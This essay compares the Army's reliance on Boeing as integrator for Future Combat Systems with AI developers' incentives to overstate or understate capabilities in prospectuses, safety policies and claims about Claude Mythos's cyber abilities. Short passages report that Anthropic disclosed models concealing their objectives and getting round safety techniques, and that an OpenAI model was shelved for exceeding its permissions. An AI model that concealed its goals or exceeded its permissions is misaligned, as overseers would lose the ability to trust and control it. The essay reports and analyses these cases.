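Boeing and the Army ran FCS through joint teams. One team managed the whole programme, and 14 more handled vehicles, the network, testing and other parts. RAND reports that under the first agreement, Boeing or SAIC led each team, with a government official as co-leader. The two sides were supposed to agree, but if they could not, the integrator's decision stood until someone resolved the dispute. The government's co-leader could appeal to a higher team, and the Army's programme manager had the final say, but the agreement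 described appeals as "not the preferred method".

The Army therefore kept formal authority over everything, but Boeing got its way whenever Army officials did not pursue a disagreement. An overworked official will let many decisions stand under such a rule, including some she would have reversed if she had studied them.

The Army was short of people who could study them. An LSI official told GAO that the network team had 28 LSI representatives for every Army representative. An Army official put the ratio at about 15 to 1 on the vehicles team, where the Army had more expertise. Both ratios overstate the Army's own staffing, because GAO counted service contractors working for the Army's programme office as Army representatives. Several government co-leaders told RAND that the programme's culture and policies held them back from exercising oversight.

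Even a small group of experts can catch a bad design if they know where to look. But the Army was shortest of experts in software and networks, which the whole concept depended on, so it was least able to check Boeing's advice where a mistake would matter most.

### Refining the requirements

A *requirement* is a condition a system must meet, such as a vehicle's maximum weight. The Army wrote the top-level requirements for the FCS brigade. Boeing and its subcontractors then analysed what was feasible, and Boeing and the Army together worked out the requirements for each vehicle, drone and sensor. This work sometimes led them to change the top-level requirements too.

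The weight of the manned vehicles shows how this worked. The Army wanted to fly them in the C-130, a medium-sized transport aircraft, so it originally limited them to 24 tons, according to GAO. Vehicles that light could not carry enough armour. After studying the problem with Boeing, the Army gave up that limit and eventually let the weight grow to as much as 29 tons, so the vehicles would have to travel in the larger C-17. Part of the cause was an advanced armour that the Army was developing itself, outside Boeing's contract, which had given less protection for its weight than expected.

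Boeing gained from the looser limit, which kept the programme going, but its advice was sound. RAND found that when development formally began in 2003, none of the vehicles was projected to be light enough for the C-130. An official who rejected the advice because Boeing stood to gain would have kept a limit that nobody could meet.

The Army never formally dropped the C-130 requirement. RAND's history, which is more detailed than GAO's on this point, distinguishes a vehicle's full combat weight from its weight when stripped down for flight. Engineers several times got permission to raise the full combat weight. The flight limit officially stayed at 19 tons until the programme ended, although the lightest vehicle already weighed 21.5 tons stripped down in mid-2003. The integrator expected further growth but predicted that weight-saving technologies would more than offset it.

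To keep the 19-ton rule, the Army loosened other requirements. The time allowed to make a vehicle fully ready to fight after a flight rose from 30 minutes to between four and six hours, so troops who were supposed to fight on arrival would have spent hours bolting on armour. The fuel on board fell from three-quarters of a tank to a quarter, and the passengers had to travel separately.

Boeing could not rewrite the requirements on its own. Engineers who asked for relief from a requirement recalled that representatives of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which wrote the requirements, usually told them to work harder on the problem. At one point the vehicle teams had submitted about 147 formal change requests, and 17 had been approved. An answer typically took 6 to 18 months. Some refusals came from the integrator, but RAND puts much of the blame on the Army's reluctance to give up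 what it had asked for.

In comments on a draft of GAO's 2007 report, the Defense Department objected to the description of Boeing's role, arguing that GAO had confused operational requirements, which the Army set, with design specifications, which any contractor helps to write. GAO partly agreed and changed its wording from requirements "definition" to "refinement", but kept its main point, that Boeing worked one level higher than a normal contractor. In a programme to build one vehicle, the Army would have set that vehicle's requirements, but in FCS it set requirements for the brigade, and Boeing was heavily involved in setting them for each vehicle.

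The department also thought the relationship was nothing unusual. Nextgov's *Army, FCS integrator relationship troubles GAO* quoted a Pentagon official who called it "typical of a prime contract for a major system". GAO answered that Boeing managed work on the government's behalf across what would once have been separate programmes. It conceded that there was no agreed definition of an LSI, so the disagreement was partly a matter of opinion.

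The department was right that the Army itself set the requirement that did so much damage. But RAND found that the Army's plan for how the brigade's parts would work together was too vague for engineers to use, so in many cases they drew up their own. The integrator and its subcontractors therefore had more influence over the design than the department's distinction suggests.

### Choosing suppliers, testing and planning production

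Boeing ran the competitions for subcontracts and signed the contracts. Army officials helped choose the subcontractors, even one four tiers below the Army that would supply a system to protect vehicles against rocket-propelled grenades. The Army also told Boeing to use General Dynamics and United Defense for the manned vehicles. Boeing therefore had less freedom than a prime contractor normally has to favour companies it was friendly with. However, losing bidders had less recourse than usual, because companies can protest to the government about the award of a federal contract, but these contracts were between private companies.

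The integrator's role in testing deserved more suspicion. The integrator and the Army jointly led the organisation that tested prototypes. Boeing had a lead role in the tests that engineers run during development, and recommended how many prototypes to build and of what kind. The Army's test command would later judge the equipment in realistic conditions, but it had to rely on Boeing to plan and run the earlier tests properly and to fix the problems they revealed. Members of the Army's test community worried that they could not stay independent while working so closely with the integrator. GAO asked whether Boeing was too involved in testing its own solution.

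GAO was worried about the structure of the arrangement, though it did not report that Boeing had rigged or misreported a test. If a vendor chooses which prototypes to build and how to test them, its results are selected evidence, even if each measurement is accurate.

By 2007 the Army was also planning to hire Boeing for the early production of the FCS cannon and of the first equipment for existing brigades, and it had made the integrator responsible for planning later improvements. This undercut one reason for having an integrator, since the Army had wanted a company whose rewards came from development. GAO warned that the arrangement could make Boeing indispensable.

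### Boeing as its own supplier

An integrator that also sells parts has a reason to recommend its own. The first agreement let Boeing develop the System of Systems Common Operating Environment (SOSCOE) itself, without a competition, and the Army approved this decision. SOSCOE was software that every FCS vehicle, drone and sensor had to work with, and people compared it to Microsoft Windows. GAO thought the success of FCS depended on it. RAND's breakdown of the agreement puts Boeing's in-house share at about $1.3 billion.

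As integrator, Boeing also held a competition for the software that would present battlefield information to soldiers, and a separate unit of Boeing won. The first agreement had a conflict-of-interest clause that required safeguards when a Boeing or SAIC unit wanted to compete, but it did not bar either company. The firewalls in McElwee's article were a similar protection. A firewall can stop one unit from passing a rival's bid to another, but it doesn't remove the company's interest in which bid wins. RAND heard related complaints about the integrator's access to competitors' confidential data, though some of those competitors had a grievance because they had lost the integrator's job to Boeing.

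The later contract barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for any new FCS subcontract at any level. It left the existing awards in place, so Boeing kept both pieces of software.

Boeing's conflict of interest was limited because it built no FCS hardware. When it advised the Army on the vehicles' weight or engines, none of its factories stood to win the order. The Army had more reason to discount Boeing's advice on software.

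### How the Army paid

The contract that the Army and Boeing settled in March 2006 was worth $17.5 billion. About $15.2 billion of that was estimated cost, which the Army would repay as Boeing and its subcontractors spent it. The rest was a fee of up to 15 per cent of the estimate. The fee would not grow if the work cost more than estimated, so Boeing had no direct reward for overspending. The fee also did not depend on FCS meeting the Army's needs, because the contract required only Boeing's best effort.

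The fee looks larger when compared with only the work the integrator would do itself. Under the first agreement and the later contract, the integrator would perform about $8.7 billion of the work and could earn $2.7 billion in fees, or roughly 30 per cent of that amount. An analysis within the Office of the Secretary of Defense found this high compared with other large development programmes.

About half of the fee was fixed, and the Army paid it in annual instalments. The other half was an incentive fee linked to nine events in the schedule. The table adds up the amounts that GAO listed for each year.

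| Fiscal year | Main event | Fee available ($ million) | Share of total fee by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | Early design review | 296 | 13% |
| 2007 | None | 178 | 21% |
| 2008 | Engineering stage | 293 | 34% |
| 2009 | Preliminary design review | 416 | 52% |
| 2010 | Engineering stage | 294 | 65% |
| 2011 | Critical design review | 447 | 84% |
| 2012–2015 | Later engineering stages and final verification | 354 | 100% |

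At the critical design review, engineers decide whether a design is stable enough to build. The Army planned to demonstrate individual prototypes, and then the whole system working together, only after that review, although such tests are usually what reveal problems. By the time of the review, Boeing could have earned 84 per cent of its fee, and the Army would have paid roughly 80 per cent of the contract's costs. Past weapon programmes had overrun their development estimates by about 28 per cent on average, and GAO found that nearly 20 points of that came after the critical design review.

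The Army paid early to encourage good work at the start, when some earlier programmes had spent too little on planning. But the incentive fee mostly rewarded activity. For one event worth about $100 million, Boeing had to update an analysis of how effective the FCS force would be, and the criteria did not specify what result it had to show.

After the Army enlarged the programme in 2004, it took responsibility for the higher cost and longer schedule, measured Boeing against the revised figures and paid the full incentive. RAND found that Boeing earned all the fees available before the 2009 restructuring. The fees are therefore little evidence of whether FCS was going well.

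Under the first agreement, a quarter of the incentive fee depended on cost, and Boeing could earn all of that quarter only if its own estimate of the equipment's average price fell along an agreed path. The Army presumably wanted to reward cheaper designs, but an estimate can also fall because the estimator has become more optimistic, and nobody can tell the difference until production starts. Officials should have discounted Boeing's cost estimates heavily for this reason alone, however honest they thought the company was.

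### What the first agreement left out

From May 2003 until September 2005, Boeing worked under an *other transaction agreement*, which is not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's ordinary rules for buying. Congress meant such agreements mainly to attract companies that do not usually work for the Pentagon, but Boeing was one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers. The Army argued that this type of agreement encouraged innovation and let the Army arrange the partnership as it liked.

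*McCain 1 Army 0* (2005) lists the ordinary protections that the agreement lacked, according to press reports: the Truth in Negotiations Act (which covers the cost and pricing data that contractors give the government), the Procurement Integrity Act, the Cost Accounting Standards and a conflict-of-interest clause. According to GAO, the agreement did have a conflict-of-interest clause, though a weak one. Senator John McCain complained that this type of agreement relieved contractors of the duty to give cost data to military auditors. He argued that such oversight could not be optional in a programme of this size. The Senate committee's report, reproduced on the contracting website Wifcon, recommended a law to make the Army replace the agreement, then worth $20.9 billion, with an ordinary contract. The Secretary of the Army ordered the change.

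A buyer should discount a company's cost figures less when these rules require the company to open its books to auditors, because without that duty it could inflate them with little risk.

The missing rules may have mattered less than McCain feared. David Graham of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had reviewed the agreement, testified that the Army had included many ordinary provisions in it and could see costs well enough to control the contractor. RAND points out that the Army could have banned Boeing from subcontracts under either kind of agreement. However, government staff told RAND that under the new contract the integrator had less flexibility and formal direction was followed more strictly.

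### Deepwater, the Coast Guard's integrator

In June 2002, a year before the Army signed its main FCS agreement, the Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman as the integrator for Deepwater, a programme to replace or modernise its ships and aircraft. The original contract was for 20 years and worth $11 billion. *The Role of Lead System Integrator* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers, 2009) compares the two programmes. Like the Army, the Coast Guard said it lacked the ability to manage the work alone, and it kept the final decision on everything important.

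Deepwater's problems appeared sooner because the program delivered ships. The integrator lengthened old 110-foot patrol boats to 123 feet. In September 2004 the hull of one, the *Matagorda*, buckled as the boat was moving to avoid a hurricane. The Coast Guard ordered stronger hulls, but the following March a strengthened boat buckled in a different place. The Coast Guard stopped the conversions in June 2005 and withdrew all eight finished boats in November 2006.

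Scott Sampson, a Coast Guard engineer, told Congress that managers had ignored his warnings that the longer hulls needed reinforcing in the middle. He accused the integrator of making decisions based on its bottom line. Philip Teel, who ran Northrop's shipbuilding business, blamed damage and an unwelded part that predated the conversion, and said the Coast Guard had made the decisions. Both men had a stake in the dispute, since Teel was defending his company and Sampson his own warnings. The buckled hulls showed that the conversion had failed, but not who was at fault.

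An outside test was more useful for checking the integrator's next claim, that a new cutter with a composite hull would last longer and cost less to maintain than a steel one. Navy officials tested the material and concluded that the hull was very unlikely to last its intended lifetime. The Coast Guard suspended the design in February 2006, before anyone had built the ship.

In April 2007 the Coast Guard took over the integrator's role on Deepwater, and Congress later restricted such contracts. Gansler and his co-authors blame Deepwater's failures on immature technology, a rushed schedule and weak oversight, and they argue that the problems of FCS were mostly not due to having an integrator. RAND similarly found that the FCS integrator generally met expectations, and it traces most cost and schedule changes to government decisions. Neither finding shows that Boeing's advice was unbiased,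 because an adviser can deliver everything the contract asks for and still favour its own software.

The Coast Guard did not have enough people to do the integrator's job after taking it back. Almost a fifth of the programme's posts were vacant, and private contractors held many of the important ones. Two months after removing Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman as integrator, the Coast Guard extended their contract by up to 43 months.

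## What AI developers gain by overstating or understating

Boeing collected its fee for as long as the Army kept FCS going, whether or not the system would ever work. An AI developer earns most of its revenue from customers who use a finished model and can stop paying if it disappoints them. It also raises money from investors, who pay now for what its models may do years later. So a developer has good reason to be accurate with customers but is strongly tempted to be optimistic with investors.

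| | Lead systems integrator on FCS | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirement | The Army, with Boeing helping to set it for each vehicle and sensor | The developer decides what to build, and customers choose among finished models |
| Who pays, and when | The Army repaid costs as they arose and planned to pay most of the fee before it tested the whole system | Customers pay as they use the model; investors pay years ahead |
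| What the vendor promises | Its best effort to develop equipment that did not yet exist | Access to a working model, plus forecasts of better ones |
| Who can test the product | The Army and Boeing together, on prototypes | Any customer after release; before that, the developer and people it admits |
| How soon an error shows | After several years | Within days or weeks for most everyday capabilities; after years for a forecast |
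| What an error costs the vendor | Little until cancellation, because the Army covered the costs and revised the targets | Lost customers, lawsuits or the withdrawal of a model |
| Whether rivals can contradict the claim | Hardly, since no rival had the same access to the design | Yes for comparisons between released models, less so for claims about AI in general |

A customer who tries a model for a week will learn whether it writes good code but may not learn how it fails. Anthropic told investors it might discover some capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

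Rivals are also a weaker check than they seem, because several of them profit when Anthropic does. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that Amazon and Google each held stakes in the company worth more than $100 billion. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the competing Grok models, stands to receive up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Milgrom and Roberts found that competing speakers help an ill-informed listener when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Google would like customers to prefer its own models, but it would lose a lot of money if investors lost confidence in Anthropic.

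### Reasons to overstate

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares, on 26 October 2026. The company wrote that AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and have a greater effect than industrialisation or electricity (Saini and Wang, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). In the company's video for investors, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could bring an "age of miracles" if developers got it right (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above its planned price range, and raised $81.3 billion.

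Anthropic will need people to keep believing in it for years. The Tech Portal put the company's cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September, and its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895 billion. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. If demand grows more slowly than Anthropic predicts, it will still owe most of the $895 billion.

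Anthropic's structure protects its managers from some of this pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force the company to make bolder claims. But employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading, so staff who describe the models in public may gain from a high share price.

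Government contracts are a weaker motive for AI developers than they were for Boeing. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's nine-month revenue in 2026, whereas Boeing's FCS contract was worth $17.5 billion. But having a military customer helps to reassure others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic had warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead other customers to delay purchases.

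Developers also make claims to attract staff. In the October 2026 prospectus, the founders called Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" that they had started largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The prospectus also listed the loss of key employees among the company's risks (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Researchers who think AI will transform the world want to work on the best models, and many want an employer that develops them carefully. Outsiders can check how good the models are much more easily than how careful the company is.

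### Reasons to understate

A company can lose money by reporting that its AI model is capable enough to trigger the company's safety rules. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* explains that under Anthropic's safety policy, capability and usage thresholds determine which security measures and release limits the company must adopt. If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to pay for the safeguards and may sell less.

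Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. It acknowledged in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, says the company's thresholds became less exact. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, the same month it raised $30 billion.

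Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets the same dates beside Anthropic's rising value, but concedes that they don't show one caused the other. They are rather weak evidence that the company gave up its promise for money, because its value rose through almost the whole period, so any change of policy would have come at a higher valuation than the one before. The loss of the numerical limits matters more, because an outsider can check whether a score passed a fixed limit, but finds it much harder to check a judgement call by people who have a product to release.

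Developers also worry about liability. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that when Anthropic went public in November 2026, it faced a lawsuit from advocacy groups accusing it and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Such an accusation makes candour legally risky, since a plaintiff can quote a company's own warnings to show that it knew.

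The threat of regulation gives all developers a reason to reassure the public. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that a serious incident at any developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its own business. Each company therefore gains a little when the public thinks its rivals' models are safe, and has less reason to point out that those models are dangerous than that they code poorly.

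The bias in a system card is likely to change direction from one part to another. A developer has a reason to look for the coding test on which its model does best, because a high score attracts customers. But a high score on a weapons test may trigger safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to test the model less thoroughly. An official who discounts every claim by the same amount could therefore underestimate the model's weapons capability, which may already be greater than the company reports.

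### Whether fear sells

Critics have long suspected that AI executives talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, or to put off regulation until some unspecified date. A late 2024 post in the Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist with a forthcoming book on the industry, argues that most technology executives play down the danger instead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, replied "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia and has perhaps gained more from AI than anyone, compared AI to a microwave oven. If fear helped sales, more of these executives would presumably spread it.

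This is a good argument against an industry-wide conspiracy, but a weaker one about particular companies. Meta and Nvidia already had enormous businesses. A young company that needs billions of dollars before it has many customers may gain more from persuading investors that its technology will change everything, even if some of the change is terrible.

OpenAI's early history gives the critics some support. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2015, before the company was founded, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2024, when OpenAI was much richer, he wrote an essay on the future of AI in which the only harm he specified was disruption to jobs. A commenter on the post thought this was entirely consistent with someone using fear to win support and dropping it once it was no longer useful. The journalist largely agreed that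 this may have happened at least once, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

But Altman did not stay reassuring. In September 2026, with OpenAI preparing to sell shares, he called even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Saini and Wang. Proponents of the hype theory can answer that fear had become useful again. But a theory that explains both executives' warnings and their silence isn't much help in deciding whether to believe a particular warning.

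The weight a warning deserves depends on what the company admits about its product. When Anthropic warns that Claude Mythos can find serious flaws in other people's software, it also gives security companies a reason to buy access. An official should treat this as a capability claim and discount it like any other. But Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended might decline. These admissions are much closer to statements against interest, because customers don't want software that hides what it is doing. They deserve more weight than the warnings about how powerful the models are.

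Even an admission of this kind can bring in some business. As Hindustan Times noted, Anthropic's prospectus paired its warnings with a suggestion that the company is best placed to deal with the risks, so a frightened customer might choose Claude because of the warnings. But speaking out can also hurt a developer. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes Anthropic's warning that its public positions on AI safety could bring investigations and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing.

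Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 34 per cent on their first day of trading. Amodei had been talking about catastrophe for years, so the rise doesn't show whether his warnings raised or lowered the price. It does show that a company can describe its product as a possible threat to humanity and still sell shares at a high price, so the description alone does less financial harm than one might expect.

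### What it cost to hold models back

Both sides of this dispute can easily make claims whether or not they are true, so the companies' actions should be better evidence. Under the theory of costly signals, an action supports a company's claim only if the company would have lost more by taking it if the claim were false.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. It gave up the revenue from selling the model to everyone, which may not have been much if the model was expensive to run and computing power was scarce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company will need even more computing than the roughly $800 billion he counts in its commitments. Anthropic may have gained a good deal in reputation. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion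 in May, but its revenue growth, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, probably explains more of that increase than Mythos does.

The restriction is therefore only modest evidence that the model is dangerous, since Anthropic might also restrict a costly model that it could not yet sell widely. OpenAI did something similar in February 2019, when it called its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full and then released it in stages over the rest of the year. A staged release only delays a company's sales.

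OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra cost it less. Axios reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Astra was the first OpenAI model to be rated "Critical" for cyber risk under the company's own safety framework. But OpenAI began selling Astra without those abilities within days, so it lost only the customers who wanted advanced cyber tools. In return it got a striking advertisement for Astra's power and a lower chance of being blamed for an attack. The precaution was sensible, but a company with an exaggerated view of its model could have afforded it too.

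Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was more expensive. Later that month Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had abandoned a public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI gave up the sales of a new model while competing with Anthropic, which had just released Claude Opus 5.5. It had little to gain in publicity, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product for most business customers. OpenAI might have shelved the model only to avoid the cost of an accident, but in that case it believed an accident was likely enough to matter. The decision is good evidence that the model had a serious fault, but much weaker evidence of how powerful it was.

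Altman also gave safety as a reason for not listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, but he gave up little by waiting, at most the chance to list early. His finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already told staff in August that the listing would come in 2027, or earlier if growth continued, according to CNBC reporting cited in ПРАЙМ's *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (2026).

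### Where a developer makes the claim

A developer who exaggerates in an interview risks little more than embarrassment. At a conference in November 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had "never felt more confident" in what the company was doing. *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan) also reported that the company's annualised revenue had risen 70 per cent in a quarter. Nobody could sue Brockman for saying he felt confident, and outsiders had no published accounts to check the growth figure against.

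A system card carries somewhat more legal risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in less than ten minutes at its third-quarter rate. The law also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim about coding ability isn't about catastrophic risk, so a customer or regulator would have to challenge it under the ordinary rules against deceptive advertising.

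Knowingly lying to a congressional committee can be a crime punishable by prison. This makes testimony more reliable on facts the witness must know, such as whether a test took place. It does less to make predictions reliable, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness didn't believe them.

A share prospectus carries the widest liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission without proving intent to deceive, and its directors and underwriters can be liable too. Congress later gave companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but excluded initial public offerings. Sincere opinions are harder to challenge in court, which may be why Anthropic's boldest prediction about the economy begins with "We believe". The company's revenue figures in a prospectus deserve far more trust than a run rate mentioned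 on stage.

Because omissions are punishable, lawyers put in every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. A general statement that AI could be catastrophic is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, because a company that thought the chance tiny would probably include the same statement. Anthropic's specific statements about what its current models have done are more informative.

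A company can say different things in different settings. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, but Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing closely and found that it discussed existential risk only briefly. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal company. Journalists, however, treated the filing as astonishingly frank. Both reactions make sense, since Mowshowitz was comparing it with Anthropic's earlier statements and the journalists were comparing it with other companies' filings. If Anthropic emphasized danger mainly to sell shares, it would be odd to emphasize it less in a document written for that purpose.

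On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary". Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside it. The two may be compatible, because a company can delay an unsafe model without slowing the rest of its research. Where they seem to differ, an official should rely on the prospectus.

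SpaceX published a prospectus before its share sale in June 2026. OpenAI filed a confidential draft the same month but had not published a prospectus by November, and early that month Brockman was still describing a listing as something for the following year. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the regulator requires OpenAI to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors. A company's silence in the weeks around a listing is not a sign that it has something to hide. Anthropic, for example, declined to answer a columnist's questions for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), citing the rules on what it may say during a share sale.

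### Who writes the rules and the contracts

Boeing helped turn the Army's general requirements for FCS into specific ones. AI developers do something similar with safety law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them write much of its contents. Anthropic has both a framework for complying with SB 53 and a voluntary safety policy, which it can change when it likes. As with the C-130 requirement, the public authority sets the broad duty, and the company's engineers know much better than the authority what meeting it involves.

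Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern outside checks on developers. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct. A developer that supports SB 813 may sincerely want outside scrutiny, but it would also gain a legal defence, and the certifiers might depend on fees from the companies they certify. Support for AB 1405 is easier to trust because the bill offers developers no such defence.

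Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements, and the governor vetoed it. A company's support for one bill is more informative when compared with its opposition to another. If it backs rules that it would largely administer itself and opposes rules that a court could enforce against it, legislators should discount its advice on both.

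Developers have had less influence over military contracts than Boeing had, because the Pentagon buys existing models from several companies and can replace one with another. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic refused a condition that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan.

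Developers still influence what the armed forces end up with. The Pentagon's strategy is to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, so the military largely gets whatever the companies chose to build and has little time to ask for anything else.

### Sceptics and agencies with interests of their own

People who doubt the developers may also gain from being believed. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. He brought some of his researchers, including Yann LeCun, who later became one of the most prominent people to accuse AI companies of spreading fear to control regulation. LeCun may be right, but he made that accusation while working for a company that would have preferred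 less talk of danger. Writers who sell books and newsletters about AI have a smaller stake, but they also do better with a strong story than a cautious one.

Defence agencies have more to gain, as the Army did when it promoted FCS to Congress. Legislators are more likely to fund an agency's AI work if they believe that the technology is powerful and that rival countries are close behind. The Pentagon also had something to gain from calling Anthropic a security risk, since it did so after the company had refused its terms. An official who discounts Anthropic's account of that dispute because the company is selling something should discount the Pentagon's account too.

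## AI developers' capability claims tested by outsiders

A developer's incentives suggest which of its claims to doubt, but an official needs a test to find out whether a claim is true. Outsiders have checked few AI claims as thoroughly as those Anthropic made in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations. Over the next eight months, a government institute, several security companies and open-source maintainers each examined some of the claims.

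### What Anthropic claimed

In *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe *vulnerabilities* (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. It also claimed a leap over earlier models in finding flaws and building *exploits*, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. It said AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at both.

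Anyone with access to the model can test whether it can carry out an attack in a laboratory. Checking a count of thousands of flaws is much harder, because somebody has to examine each one, and Anthropic would not publish most of them until the software's owners had repaired them. The company described a few that the owners had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

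For many of the others, Anthropic published a *cryptographic hash*, a short string computed from a description of the flaw. Once the company releases the description, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This stops the company from later replacing a weak finding with a better one, but it doesn't show that a flaw is serious, or even real. Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days.

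### What the sceptics found missing

Six days after the announcement, the security blog flyingpenguin reviewed the model's 244-page system card in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. The blog found seven pages on cyber ability, which did not count or list the new flaws, break them down by severity, or give a *false-positive rate*, the share of reports that turn out to be wrong. The figure of "thousands" appeared only in Anthropic's announcements. The need for secrecy explains the missing list, but a false-positive rate would not have helped an attacker. By Grossman's reasoning about sellers who withhold information, the blog was right to be suspicious.

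The security company VulnCheck noted in June that Anthropic had publicly named only one flaw with an official catalogue number at launch, and that this flaw was missing from Anthropic's new public ledger. The ledger included it by November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* traced the "thousands" to an extrapolation. Reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in about 90 per cent of them, and Anthropic had assumed that the rest were similar.

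Sceptics also criticised Anthropic's best-known test result. The company gave Mythos 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages, with five attempts at each. The model built a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4 per cent. But an older Claude model had found the flaws, Mozilla had already repaired them, and the test left out the browser's other defences. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. Without those two, the success rate fell to 4.4 per cent, and flyingpenguin concluded that the advance was little more than a "rounding error".

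According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of 250 attempts at the same test Mythos took. Mythos was far better at turning a promising known flaw into a working exploit, a narrow but dangerous skill. However, Anthropic designed and ran the test, and nobody outside the company had repeated it by September.

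Other sceptics agreed with Newport that Mythos roughly fit the existing trend, or thought it was no better than its rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several cyber tests. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws "is just not true", and objected that Anthropic offered "trust us" in place of details.

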